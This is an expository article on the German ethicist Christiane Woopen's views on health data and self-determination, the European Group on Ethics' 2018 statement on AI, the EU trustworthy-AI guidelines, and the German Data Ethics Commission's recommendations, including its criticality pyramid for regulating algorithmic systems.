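# Christiane Woopen on data ethics and algorithmic systems in German and EU policy

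## Who is Christiane Woopen, and what does Woopen argue about technology and self-determination?

Christiane Woopen (born 1962) is a German physician and medical ethicist who has advised the German government and the European Commission on new technology. She chaired the German Ethics Council, Germany's standing national ethics body, from 2012 to 2016. From 2017 to 2021 she chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the European Commission. In 2018 and 2019 she and the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst led the Data Ethics Commission, a 16-member expert body that the German government set up to advise it on data and software. Because these bodies write collectively, the evidence for Woopen's own opinions is what she has signed or said in public, mostly about medicine.

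### Career and basic terms

Woopen studied medicine in Cologne from 1982 to 1988 and then worked for two years in gynaecology and obstetrics at a hospital there, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. med. Christiane Woopen*. She studied philosophy at Bonn and Hagen between 1990 and 1995. Her 2005 habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, combined the two subjects. Its topic, according to the Center for Life Ethics, the Bonn institute she now directs, was an ethics of goods based on a theory of action, which she applied to the genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

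The University of Cologne appointed Woopen professor of ethics and theory of medicine in 2009. In 2013 she became founding director of ceres, its centre for the ethics, law, economics and social science of health. On 1 October 2021 she moved to the University of Bonn as its first Heinrich Hertz Professor and founded the Center for Life Ethics. The University of Bonn's page *Christiane Woopen* lists the ethics of AI, neuroethics and ethical theory among her research interests.

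Her council work began before any of these posts. IxTheo's *Woopen, Christiane 1962-*, an entry in a theological bibliography, lists her as a member of the National Ethics Council from 2001 to 2008 and of its successor, the German Ethics Council, from 2008 to 2016. The Council published its opinion on big data and health in November 2017, after she had left, so the opinion is not evidence of her views.

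Such an advisory body brings together people from medicine, law, philosophy and other fields, who hear evidence, argue and publish an opinion. It can clarify what a dispute is about, give a parliament recommendations, and show legislators where well-informed people still disagree. It cannot make law, fine a company or take a product off the market, and a government is free to ignore it. Its members also negotiate the text of its opinions, so a chair may sign sentences that she would never have written alone. Woopen has treated this kind of advice as something to be scrutinized. On slides for a lecture to medical researchers, *Über Hochmut und Demut einer Medizin der Zukunft* ("On the Hubris and Humility of a Medicine of the Future"), Woopen (2023) listed the role of science-based policy advice among the topics for a possible review of Germany's handling of the pandemic.

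The Data Ethics Commission uses "algorithmic system" to mean software that informs, shapes or makes decisions, together with the people and data around it. AI is one kind of algorithmic system. A hospital program that scores patients for their risk of a second heart attack would count whether it runs on machine learning or on ten fixed rules, and the nurses who act on the score are part of the system.

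Woopen defined self-determination in *Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen* (2017) ("Digitalisation in Health Care"), a speech she gave in Freiburg on 24 May 2017 to the German Medical Assembly, the annual parliament of the country's doctors. The speech is the fullest statement of her views on medicine and data. She conceded that philosophers dispute the concept and took it to mean carrying out one's own decisions and plans, and so developing one's personality according to one's own values and preferences. She played on the German word, *Selbstbestimmung*, to say that a person determines the self by choosing. In her account, self-determination always happens among other people, who shape the conditions for it, and its moral weight comes from human dignity and freedom. The Data Ethics Commission later used the term "digital self-determination" to apply the idea to a data society, where it includes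 control over one's personal data.

### What an informed patient needs

Woopen was urging patients to take charge before AI became a public issue. In 2014 she gave a lecture in Weimar titled "Emanzipiert Euch!" ("Emancipate yourselves!"), with a subtitle about the uneducated patient. Three years later, she told doctors in Freiburg that patients need skills, information and an awareness of their own values to decide freely.

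Nearly everyone has trouble with the skills. Older people may struggle with the devices, and hardly anyone outside the field can follow how an algorithm finds a pattern in a huge dataset. Woopen quoted the Dutch researcher Rinie van Est and his group, who had observed that individuals are becoming more transparent while the technology around them becomes more opaque. She wanted schools to teach the basics. She also thought doctors could explain to individual patients what lies behind an analysis and what it means for their lives, but said medical schools were not training them to do so.

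Information includes both patients' own records and general knowledge about health. German constitutional law already protects people's right to decide who may know what about them, and when. Woopen thought patients who wanted all their data should be able to get them without excessive technical hurdles and without a doctor present. Impatient with the slow progress, she remarked that Germany's electronic health card was years older than the smartphone. She answered the expected objection about data protection by saying that shielding patients from themselves is only one way to protect data. The state can also demand the best available security against intruders and punish misuse by employers, insurers or advertisers severely enough to make it unprofitable. She did not say whether penalties would deter a company beyond the reach of German courts, though she did suggest that the United Nations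 could conclude a treaty on data protection.

General knowledge depends on what researchers call health literacy, the ability and motivation to find, understand, judge and apply health information. Woopen cited a representative survey in which about half of Germans had too little of it. Since nobody checks the quality of what "Dr Google" turns up, she proposed that an authorised body mark trustworthy websites, and she held the state partly responsible for this. Her later research also placed responsibility for health literacy on the health system. A 2021 article she co-wrote on the treatment of patients from other cultures is titled "The system has to be health literate, too".

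### Health data as a public good

Woopen told her audience that her main concern was the responsibility to make use of opportunities, and that this would disappoint those who expected an ethicist to talk about limits. She argued that medicine loses enormous amounts of data and that people die as a result. A drug may do very well in a clinical trial under standard conditions and then fail or do harm in daily use, because patients take it wrongly or combine it with five others. Old people with several illnesses suffer most from this gap, since researchers usually leave them out of trials. Records from ordinary care could show how these patients fare. She warned that a correlation is not a cause, and wanted findings from these records to guide the planning of new trials.

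From this she concluded that clinical data should count as a public good, a position in tension with the right to decide who knows what. She reconciled the two through consent. Studies showed that many patients would release anonymised data for research, and she mentioned data donation and management by a trustee as possible models. She still held this view five years later. The Center for Life Ethics lists a 2022 contribution in which, according to its title, she demands that Germany turn the data from a billion euros of daily health spending into knowledge that helps people.

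### Doctors and artificial intelligence

Woopen did not believe that doctors would become superfluous, although some technologists expected software to replace them. She reminded her audience that Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had predicted in 2012 that technology would replace 80 per cent of doctors. She liked one thing about visions like his, which was that they put the capable patient at the centre.

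Woopen criticised the doctors instead. In a 2016 survey, more than half of Germany's office-based physicians called informed patients at least problematic, and almost a third thought that reading up on a condition mostly leaves patients confused and less trusting. Woopen took this as a sign that medical paternalism had survived. She favoured a partnership in which doctors contribute medical knowledge and patients contribute knowledge of their own lives. This is usually called shared decision-making, but she preferred "participatory treatment process" because treatment involves more than decisions.

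Woopen argued that AI should change how doctors spend their time. If decision-support programs such as IBM's Watson take over much of the expert knowledge, doctors are left with attention and communication, and the average contact of six minutes is too short for either. She therefore called for more time with patients and a medical degree that prepares students for digital care. Her evidence for the doctors' advantage was thin. In a 2015 survey of some 3,000 patients in the United States, Britain and Germany, about half named privacy, conversation and eye contact as decisive for a good relationship with their doctor. The survey bore the name of Nuance, a company that sells speech-recognition software to physicians, and its respondents had never used a chatbot like today's. Woopen herself warned that doctors would quickly lose out to a friendly adviser in an Apple service centre who had good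 answers, more time and more empathy.

### Technology in the service of human purposes

These positions rest on a general claim that the purposes technology serves have to come from outside it. On slides from her Cologne years, Woopen (2019) described ethics as dealing with the flourishing life, both of individuals and of a society with its institutions. According to her Bonn profile, her research examines how people can shape technological and economic change so that it serves "the unfolding of lives". In Freiburg she said that digitalisation has nothing useful to contribute to a person's values, and that it can corrupt them through personalised advertising, nudging (small design choices that steer behaviour) and commercially motivated recommendations. People soon stop thinking about things they find convenient.

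Woopen also applied this worry to politics. She argued that whoever has the data has the power, and that a few companies in Silicon Valley were using it to pursue their own ideas of how people should live. She called some of those ideas good and even a blessing, but she thought a democratic procedure should set the conditions under which people live, rather than a handful of data owners.

One of Woopen's own examples is a heart attack survivor whose body sensors could detect the next problem early and alert the doctor. Some patients will want that safety, and others would rather not think about their health all day. Woopen left the choice open, and nothing in her argument counts against the sensors. But she said that discrimination by data must not undermine Germany's solidarity-based health system through bonus schemes or data-based tariffs, and she added, "Freedom is more important than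 health." In the 2023 slides, she required participatory measures in medicine to avoid serious disadvantages for people who cannot or do not want to take part. An insurer that charged patients more for declining the sensors would fail this test, even if the higher charge saved lives. German insurers have long paid small bonuses for check-ups and exercise courses, and Woopen did not say how large a reward must become before going without it amounts to a penalty.

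Woopen's emphasis shifted somewhat between 2017 and 2023. In Freiburg she described big data as a technical approximation to a full view of the human being, covering body, mind and social life, although there too she ended by saying that people are more than their data. The later slides focus on prediction. A person who learns of a raised risk of dementia, cancer or psychosis may reconsider work, insurance, travel and having children long before any illness appears. Woopen closed the lecture with two contrasting lists. The first groups a focus on the individual with exclusion, a presumptuous claim to define the healthy life, and the idea of life as "a sum of data". The second lists relationships, communication and participation instead.

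None of this is a view on today's chatbots. Woopen gave the Freiburg speech more than five years before ChatGPT was released. The Center for Life Ethics lists a selection of her publications up to 2025, and no title in it is on generative AI. Her most recent signed work on the design of technology, from February 2025, is about devices and services for health and care.

### Is "human-centred" too vague?

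Almost anyone can agree that technology should put human beings at the centre, but that principle does not tell a hospital which value should give way when two conflict. In *Navigating many voices*, Juhasz, Gianni and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that the abstract principles in guidelines for ethical AI are difficult to translate into practice. They do not discuss Woopen, but the criticism applies to her. One of the 2023 slides lists more than fifty values, including dignity, efficiency, transparency, solidarity and liability, without indicating which comes first.

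Woopen gave a partial answer on another slide in the same lecture, where she ranked goods by their relation to action, the approach named in the title of her 2005 thesis.

| Order | Kind of good | Woopen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Goods that make action possible | Life, health, freedom, self-determination, justice, privacy, a secure livelihood, peace |
| Second | Goods that make success possible | Health, self-respect, self-determination, privacy, education, freedom from discrimination |
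| Third | Goods that people pursue as goals | Wealth, reputation, a career, beauty, a trip around the world |

If higher-order goods take precedence, some conflicts have a clear solution. A company's wish to earn money from patient records is a third-order good, so it yields to the patients' privacy. The scheme helps less where medicine most needs it, since health, freedom and privacy are all first-order goods. Three of the goods also appear in two orders at once, presumably because a person needs some health to act at all and more of it to succeed.

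Woopen's other statements consistently put freedom first. She ranked it above health in the 2017 speech, and according to the title of a 2024 interview, she traces the crisis of democracy to a fading conviction that freedom is the fundamental good for all people. This ranking settles the case of the heart patient, whose refusal mainly endangers the patient, but it does not obviously settle cases where one person's freedom harms other people's health. If clinical data are a public good and their loss kills, everyone who refuses to share records makes research a little worse for the next patient. Woopen's models of donation and trusteeship work as long as enough people agree, and she does not say in the speech what should happen if they do not.

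Woopen's latest answer is a method called "ethics by design". In *From applied ethics to innovation practice*, Mehlich and Woopen (2025) observe that developers often address a technology's ethical, legal and social effects too late, when regulators and users already have to live with them. Their method has developers identify and analyse the ethical implications of each design choice early, and they report that it helps teams reach decisions in line with ethical values. *Navigating many voices* describes a related approach in a Dutch project on poverty and debt, where the researchers revise their ethical judgements as the project proceeds. A team planning a research database this way would face the question of refusal before anyone drafted a consent form. It would still have to decide how much freedom to refuse is worth when refusals disadvantage other patients.

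## What did Woopen's European ethics group say about AI?

As chair of the European Group on Ethics (EGE), Woopen endorsed a text on AI that was much broader in scope than anything she had said about medicine.

### The group and its chair

According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), the European Commission created a forerunner of the EGE in November 1991 to advise on biotechnology. In December 1997 it replaced this with the EGE, which covers all of science and technology. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016), the group has up to 15 unpaid members, who meet in confidence, seek consensus and elect their own chair. They answer questions from the Commission and can propose a subject through the chair, but the Commission has to agree to it, so they have less freedom in choosing a subject than in what they say about it. The Commission replaced the 2016 decision within days,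 and the 2021 decision has the same rules on these points.

Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker and the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, launched a new group on 30 March 2017, according to the European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017). Woopen became its chair that year. The group's mandate ended on 28 May 2021, and in January 2022 EU Reporter (2022) reported the names of 15 newly appointed members. By June 2023 the chair was Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist who had been a member under Woopen, according to the University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*.

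The EGE normally writes opinions, which survey the science, analyse the ethics at length and end in recommendations. When advice is urgent, it can issue a short statement instead, as it did for AI. Its 20-page *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* is dated 9 March 2018, and all 15 members adopted it. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft, was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology in Delft. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* calls him the "sole rapporteur", so the wording is probably more his than Woopen's.

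### Why "autonomous" stands in quotation marks

The statement is about machines that already worked without a person directing each step, such as those that traded shares in milliseconds, braked cars, classified people and imposed fines. Engineers call such systems autonomous. The EGE kept the word in quotation marks because in philosophy autonomy means a person's capacity to make laws for herself and to choose her own norms and goals. This capacity requires self-awareness and the ability to act on reasons, and the group held that only humans have it.

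The EGE argued that no machine can have the moral standing of a person or share in human dignity, because no machine is autonomous in the philosophical sense. Dignity also requires that people can intervene meaningfully in matters that concern them. A company may automate its production line, but neither companies nor public authorities may manage people like objects or data, even where the technology would allow it. Human beings also keep moral responsibility, whether that means explaining a result, paying for the damage or taking the blame.

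The first step is the weakest. The EGE asserted that no artefact, however advanced, could be autonomous in the original sense, and it gave no argument that this would hold for future machines. Someone who thinks a future machine might be self-aware has no reason to accept the claim. But the practical conclusions still hold as long as the machines in use cannot answer for what they do.

The group relied on "meaningful human control" to keep people responsible. The campaign organisation Article 36 had developed this principle for weapons, and it means that people, not computers, ultimately remain in control. The group did not say how much control is enough, and wrote that attention now had to turn to that question.

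Public debate about self-driving cars had mostly focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which every available choice kills someone. The EGE found this narrow and too reliant on calculation. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at night, one second after warning the person behind the wheel to take over. In the trolley framing, the issue is whether the software should have swerved. The EGE's questions are about earlier decisions: who chose a one-second warning, which values guided the design, and who had the authority to weigh them against each other. The car cannot be responsible. The person behind the wheel appears formally responsible, but nobody can take meaningful control in a second, and the group warned against using people as moral "crumple zones" to absorb liability. This leaves the manufacturer and the authority that allowed the car on the road. The EGE did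 not divide responsibility between them, but asked governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable.

The group was more reserved about weapons than its premises might suggest. It observed that weapons software differs little from civilian software. It reported that most states in the United Nations talks wanted to prohibit weapons that require no meaningful human control, but it did not call for a prohibition itself.

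### Nine principles

The EGE based its principles on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

| Principle | What the EGE drew from it |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limits on how algorithms classify people, and on letting people believe that a machine is human |
| Autonomy | People choose whether, when and how to delegate to a machine, and understand it well enough to stop it |
| Responsibility | AI serves a social and environmental good that democratic deliberation has defined; developers take precautions against misuse |
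| Justice, equity and solidarity | Equal access to the benefits, early correction of biased data, and vigilance over threats to shared insurance |
| Democracy | Public debate decides the main questions of regulation; technology must not subvert political choice |
| Rule of law and accountability | Access to courts and redress, with a clear allocation of liability |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict tests before release, covering hacking and emotional harm as well as accidents |
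| Data protection and privacy | No use of data without informed consent, and freedom from surveillance |
| Sustainability | Priority for the environment and for future generations |

Some of this, especially data protection, was already law, but other parts went further. Under privacy, the group pointed to a debate about two new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one "to not be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". Taken literally, the second would rule out most fitness apps, but the EGE suggested only that the debate deserved consideration. Under solidarity, the group worried that detailed data on individuals would strain mutual health insurance, a concern Woopen had raised with German doctors the year before. It was harshest on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. It compared this to a caste system because it treats people who merely have different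 properties as different kinds of people.

Like the values on Woopen's 2023 slide, the nine principles come without an order of precedence.

Engineers' associations, companies and research groups had already produced their own AI principles, including the 23 Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published with hundreds of signatories. The EGE called these efforts a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" and warned that developers could move to regions with lower standards and that a few industries or disciplines could dominate the debate. It wanted the EU to lead a broad public deliberation that would produce a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework. It also asked the Commission to investigate which existing legal instruments could deal with the problems and whether new ones were necessary, but did not specify what a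 new law should contain.

### The letter to Juncker

The Commission responded the same day by inviting applications for a new expert group. According to the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), the group was to draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, "building on" the EGE's statement. It became the High-Level Expert Group on AI and had 52 members, many of them from industry. Only four were philosophers, according to slides for the European Parliament by Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group.

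The EGE's statement included a list of principles. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. According to Research Professional News' *Input sought on AI ethics* (2018), the group presented its draft as an advance on earlier efforts because it offered concrete guidance rather than a list of principles.

On 5 February 2019 the Commission published a letter from Woopen to Juncker. She wrote on behalf of the EGE, which she said had "serious concerns" about the approach, the vision of society and the ethical reasoning behind early work on AI ethics for the Commission. In the passages quoted by Research Professional News, she warned of an approach that seemed to assume "technological mastery to be an end in itself" and to consider values only as long as they did not hinder progress. She did not name the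 expert group in those passages, but she was obviously criticising its draft.

Woopen objected to putting means before ends. She had already said in her Freiburg speech that the purposes of technology have to come from outside it, so her own view and the group's seem to coincide here. Prainsack (2019) made the same point more bluntly in *Setting the Scene*, slides for a seminar at the European Parliament six weeks later: "Technologies in the service of values, not the other way round!"

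The charge looks severe when measured against the draft's declared aims. According to Mondaq's *Draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence published by the European Commission*, the overarching principle was that AI should be human-centric and increase human well-being. Trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights and values, and technical robustness. But the draft also reasoned that humanity can reap the benefits of AI only if it can trust the technology. Woopen had a point if this means that values matter because they produce trust, and trust matters because it speeds adoption, since there would then be little reason to uphold a value that slows adoption and earns no trust.

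The European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a partly redacted report, records a Commission official telling churches and humanist associations in January that a member of the EGE had attended the expert group's meetings. Either that member's advice had not prevailed or the EGE wanted to object in public as well.

### What changed in the final guidelines

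The expert group presented its final text on 8 April 2019. It now required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found that the final text kept many of the draft's core elements and added more on existing legislation and on conflicts between ethical requirements. The seven requirements listed in EUA's *Artificial intelligence* overlap heavily with the EGE's principles. The requirements include human oversight, privacy, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being. Democracy and solidarity have their own headings in the EGE's list but not among the seven requirements.

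The evidence on how values relate to progress suggests the opposite. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives had succeeded in removing unalterable ethical principles from the text. Without such limits, any value can be traded for some benefit, which is close to what Woopen had feared. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. The Commission described ethical AI as a "win-win proposition" that was essential in itself and would also give European companies a competitive advantage, but that does not help a company for which ethics is only a cost.

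The final text thus met the letter's objections in part at best, and any effect of the letter is impossible to isolate. The public consultation on the draft had closed on 1 February, four days before the letter appeared, with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Some of those comments may well have made the same points. At the January meeting, the Conference of European Churches had already complained that the draft showed too little concern for the environment, a subject the final requirements cover.

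### Did ethics take the place of law?

A more basic criticism of both groups is that they turn political conflicts into questions about the right values. Some people win and others lose when it is decided whether an authority may score citizens, or who bears the risk of an experimental car. A panel of appointed experts looks for wording that all its members can sign, and meanwhile no parliament has to vote. In his slides, Metzinger defines "ethics washing" in these terms, as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

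Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) made the most careful version of this criticism in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, which includes the EGE as one of its cases. Advocates of ethics argue that the law is too slow for new technology and that obeying it is not enough. Van Dijk and Casiraghi replied that new technology can overtake ethical norms too, and that ethics bodies lack both a democratic mandate and the checks that bind courts and legislatures. They also observed that these bodies claim to go beyond the law but tend to base their work on legal texts. The EGE's statement fits this description, since its principles rest on the treaties and the Charter. The risk is that a right people can enforce in court comes to be treated as just one of nine values.

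The EGE's statement asked for a legal framework as well as an ethical one, wanted "efficient mechanisms of binding law" to allocate responsibility, and reserved key decisions on regulation for democratic debate, so the group was probably not trying to delay legislation. But it first called for a "process", which a government in no hurry can prolong for years. The Commission took up the idea of principles, and the result was guidelines that companies could endorse voluntarily. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI due to be finalised* (2019) noted before their completion that even these were officially no substitute for regulation.

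It is hard to judge whether this detour delayed legislation, because nobody knows how soon the Commission would have acted without it. Larsson (2021) recalls in *AI in the EU* that Ursula von der Leyen, as candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission published a White Paper with regulatory options in February 2020, and the AI Act followed in 2024. Tobias Keber's introduction to Brink, Grimm and colleagues' *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024) ("Data Law in the Context of Digital Ethics") describes a similar sequence, in which the fashion for ethics peaked around 2019 and many of its subjects then became matters of law. Keber thinks ethics bodies can still be useful if they are more open about how they work. The EGE would struggle to meet that condition because its discussions are confidential.

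The sequence suggests that ethics helped lead to law at least as much as it hindered it. It does not show that guidelines are enough without enforcement. Although the European consumer federation BEUC had a seat in the expert group, BEUC (2019) told the Commission that ethical guidance was a helpful start but not enough, and that consumers needed strong and enforceable rights. The Data Ethics Commission, which Woopen was helping to lead when she wrote to Juncker, also held that ethics cannot replace regulation.

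## What did the Data Ethics Commission propose for data and algorithmic systems?

The German government wanted the Data Ethics Commission to produce something closer to a law than the EGE's list of principles. In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the governing parties promised a commission that would propose a framework for data policy, algorithms and AI within one year. They hoped that settling data ethics questions would speed up digital development and help overcome social conflicts over data, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission*. The commission was to give the interior and justice ministries recommendations, including suggestions for possible legislation. The ministries ran its secretariat, but the commission worked independently.

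### Sixteen members and one year

The government appointed the 16 members on 18 July 2018, and they started work on 4 September. Wendehorst, Woopen's co-chair, was a professor of civil law in Vienna. Lawyers were the largest group, and the other members included computer scientists, a philosopher and a theologian. The Federation of German Industries, the consumer federation vzbv and the federal data protection commissioner each held a seat and had different interests in the outcome. The commissioner's seat passed from Andrea Voßhoff to her successor, Ulrich Kelber. Kelber (2019) writes in *Alle meine Daten* ("All My Data") that his membership began with his appointment that January.

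Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, described her work as a member of the commission in an article in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020) ("Who Is Responsible for Artificial Intelligence?"). The members met every month for at least two days, unpaid and on top of their jobs, and spent several more days in July 2019 arguing over drafts. They agreed quickly on abstract statements and saw the need for discussion only when they looked at details, so they worked through concrete scenarios to find common ground. Few members had thorough training in ethics, despite the commission's name, but Hansen thought the surplus of lawyers suited the mandate.

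The members adopted the recommendations by consensus. Hansen (2019) explained in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* ("The Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission"), slides for a computing conference, that members reworked the text until everyone found it acceptable. Nobody filed a dissenting vote, though not every member examined every subject thoroughly. An industry president and a consumer advocate could therefore both accept the text, but readers cannot tell which of its ideas came from Woopen.

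The commission presented its 240-page report in Berlin on 23 October 2019. The report makes 75 recommendations, 35 on data and 40 on algorithmic systems. In a press release from the University of Cologne, Woopen said it was "like a construction plan for a bridge" to a future in which everyone's fundamental rights are safe, and that politics, business and science now had to build the bridge. The comparison is a little generous, because the commission left many specifics to legislators.

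### Why principles are not enough

The official German summary by the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) opens with seven principles: dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. Most of them also appear in the EGE's statement.

The commission agreed with critics of ethics bodies that such principles cannot replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and a democratically elected legislature has to make the central decisions. Regulation also gives citizens and companies a reason to trust that ethical standards will guide the changes around them.

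The commission wanted to combine legislation with technical standards, self-regulation, education and the design of the technology itself, rather than turn all of ethics into law. It thought that some ethically relevant matters do not belong in a statute, and that some legal rules have purely practical purposes. It also warned that rigid, detailed laws could slow German companies down until they fell behind international competitors.

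### Two perspectives

The government had asked about algorithmic predictions and decisions, AI, and data. The commission reduced these to two topics, data and algorithmic systems, and treated AI as part of the second. In *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, slides for a lecture in Trier, Wendehorst (2021) called it "not useful to quarrel" about the proper definition of AI. In her view, the ethical and legal consequences may depend more on whether there is an algorithmic system than on how it was built.

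From the data perspective, the commission looked at where data come from and how their use affects the people connected with them. From the algorithm perspective, it looked at a system's effects on anyone, including people with no connection to the data. For example, a program that chooses sites for ambulance stations from traffic counts may process no personal data, in which case data protection law does not apply to it, but people in a badly served district could still die waiting for an ambulance. The commission concluded that the two perspectives complement each other and typically need different legal instruments.

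### Who has rights in shared data?

Several parties often help to create the same data. When a farmer ploughs a field with a connected tractor, the farmer's work and the manufacturer's sensors produce the readings together, and the manufacturer may be the only one who can get at them. The commission proposed five factors for deciding what the farmer can demand:

- how much, and in what way, the farmer contributed to the data;
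- how weighty the farmer's interest in the right is;
- how weighty the opposing interests of the manufacturer or third parties are, allowing for safeguards or payment;
- what interest the general public has;
- how power is distributed between the two sides.

Suppose the farmer wants to take the readings to an independent repair shop. The farmer helped produce them, has a practical need for them and is the weaker party, and the public benefits if repair shops compete. The manufacturer may object that the readings reveal trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement might be enough to protect them. The farmer would find it much harder to claim a share of the manufacturer's profits from the data, which the commission would allow only under extremely narrow conditions. The commission applied separate conditions to demands that someone stop using data, correct them or grant access to them.

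The factors have no fixed weights, so two courts could decide the same case differently. The commission still preferred them to "data ownership", an exclusive right modelled on property in physical things or on intellectual property. It believed ownership would solve no existing problems and would create new ones. In the tractor case, a legislature would have to pick one owner for data that two parties had produced, and the owner could then deny the other access.

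The commission also advised against describing personal data as payment for a free service. Regardless of the legal term used, it wanted consumers to have a reasonable alternative to releasing their data for commercial use, such as a paid version of the service.

### Trustees, anonymity and health

Digital self-determination is hard for people who must answer a consent request on every website. The commission saw great potential in data trust schemes, which range from a simple dashboard of privacy settings to a service that manages a person's data and consent. But it warned that some intermediaries would pretend to serve their clients while pursuing their own profit or someone else's. It therefore asked for EU rules to protect people from such intermediaries and to secure the functions that honest ones need to operate.

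For research, the commission relied heavily on anonymisation, which removes the link between data and a person, and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that someone can still reverse. It proposed technical standards, and anyone who followed the one for anonymisation could presume that the data no longer counted as personal. New technology may make it possible to identify people in data that were once anonymous, so the commission also wanted criminal penalties for de-anonymisation. It proposed similar penalties for reversing pseudonyms without one of a few narrowly defined justifications. Penalties cannot make exposed data secret again, and they deter a hospital or a university more than a data broker abroad.

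In health care, the commission called for a rapid expansion of digital infrastructure. It wanted an electronic patient record, developed with the people concerned, that would strengthen patients' control over their information. It supported in principle a "learning healthcare system", in which data from everyday treatment are used to continually improve care, much as Woopen had urged in 2017. Its support was conditional on better protection against discrimination, for example through bans on exploiting sensitive data for other purposes. It also wanted the law to recognise new forms of consent and to harmonise the research rules that differ between German states and between EU countries.

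Woopen had left open how much an insurer may reward people for letting it monitor them. The commission addressed this question by recommending strict conditions for personalised insurance rates. The data must not intrude on the core of private life, there must be a clear causal link between the data and the risk, and the price difference between personalised and ordinary rates would have to stay below a percentage that the commission did not specify.

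### Three kinds of decision

The commission distinguished three ways an algorithmic system can be involved in a decision, such as a bank's decision whether to lend money.

In an *algorithm-based* decision, a person decides with the help of calculated information. A loan officer, for example, considers a computed debt ratio along with the rest of the file. In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a person still decides, but the system's output limits her freedom in practice. The officer sees a red light on the screen and would have to justify any departure from it to her manager. In an *algorithm-determined* decision, the consequence follows automatically, as when a website rejects the applicant and no employee sees the case.

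Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The commission wanted safeguards for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions as well, because in practice the system's influence on them can be almost as strong. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the stricter rules by having an employee approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. In exchange, the commission would replace the prohibition in Article 22 with more flexible protections that increase with the risk.

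### The criticality pyramid

The commission wanted the requirements for an algorithmic system to rise with its criticality, meaning its potential for harm. This potential depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

The severity of potential harm depends on which rights and interests are at risk, how badly an individual could suffer, how many people are affected and how large the total damage could be. It also includes damage to society beyond the sum of individual losses. The likelihood of harm depends on the algorithm's role in the decision, how complex the decision is, its effects and whether they are reversible. Both severity and likelihood can change with the operator, since a state agency or a company with great market power can do more harm with the same program.

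The assessment also covers the people and data around the software. Hansen's article in FIfF-Kommunikation uses a spam filter as an example. Hardly any users understand how the filter works, but this matters little if it moves suspicious messages to a folder they check regularly. The same code would be more critical if it deleted those messages unseen, because a job offer or a court notice could be lost for good.

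| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures beyond the general quality requirements for products |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use, such as a licence |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter transparency and possibly a live interface for "always-on" official oversight |
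| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

These measures are options more than fixed requirements. The commission says licensing "may be justified" at Level 3 and that other measures should be applied as needed. At Level 4, transparency can include publishing the factors in a calculation, their weights, the data and the decision model. The live interface would let an authority monitor the system while it runs, instead of waiting for complaints or an annual audit. For this to help, the authority would need staff who understand what they are monitoring.

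Hansen gave drinks machines and human-checked spam filters as examples of Level 1, and autonomous weapons as an example of Level 5. Most software would be at the bottom of the pyramid. Wendehorst emphasised that most algorithmic systems need no regulation.

### Personalised prices and credit scores

Hansen used pricing examples to show how criticality rises from Level 2 to Level 4, apparently with one example for each level. An online shop that charges everyone more for umbrellas when it rains is using dynamic pricing. Customers may be annoyed, but they all see the same price and can buy elsewhere. At Level 2, the shop would have to disclose that an algorithm sets the price and publish a risk assessment.

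The shop moves up a level if it personalises the price. The program now estimates what each customer is willing to pay, perhaps from an expensive phone or an urgent search at midnight. It could systematically charge some groups more, and customers would struggle to notice because they do not see each other's prices. At Level 3, an authority might have to approve the program before the shop uses it.

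If the seller also dominates its market, customers have no alternative and the system reaches Level 4, even if the software is unchanged from the previous step. A dominant seller might have to publish the factors behind its prices and give the supervisor a live interface, while a small competitor using the same program would only need approval.

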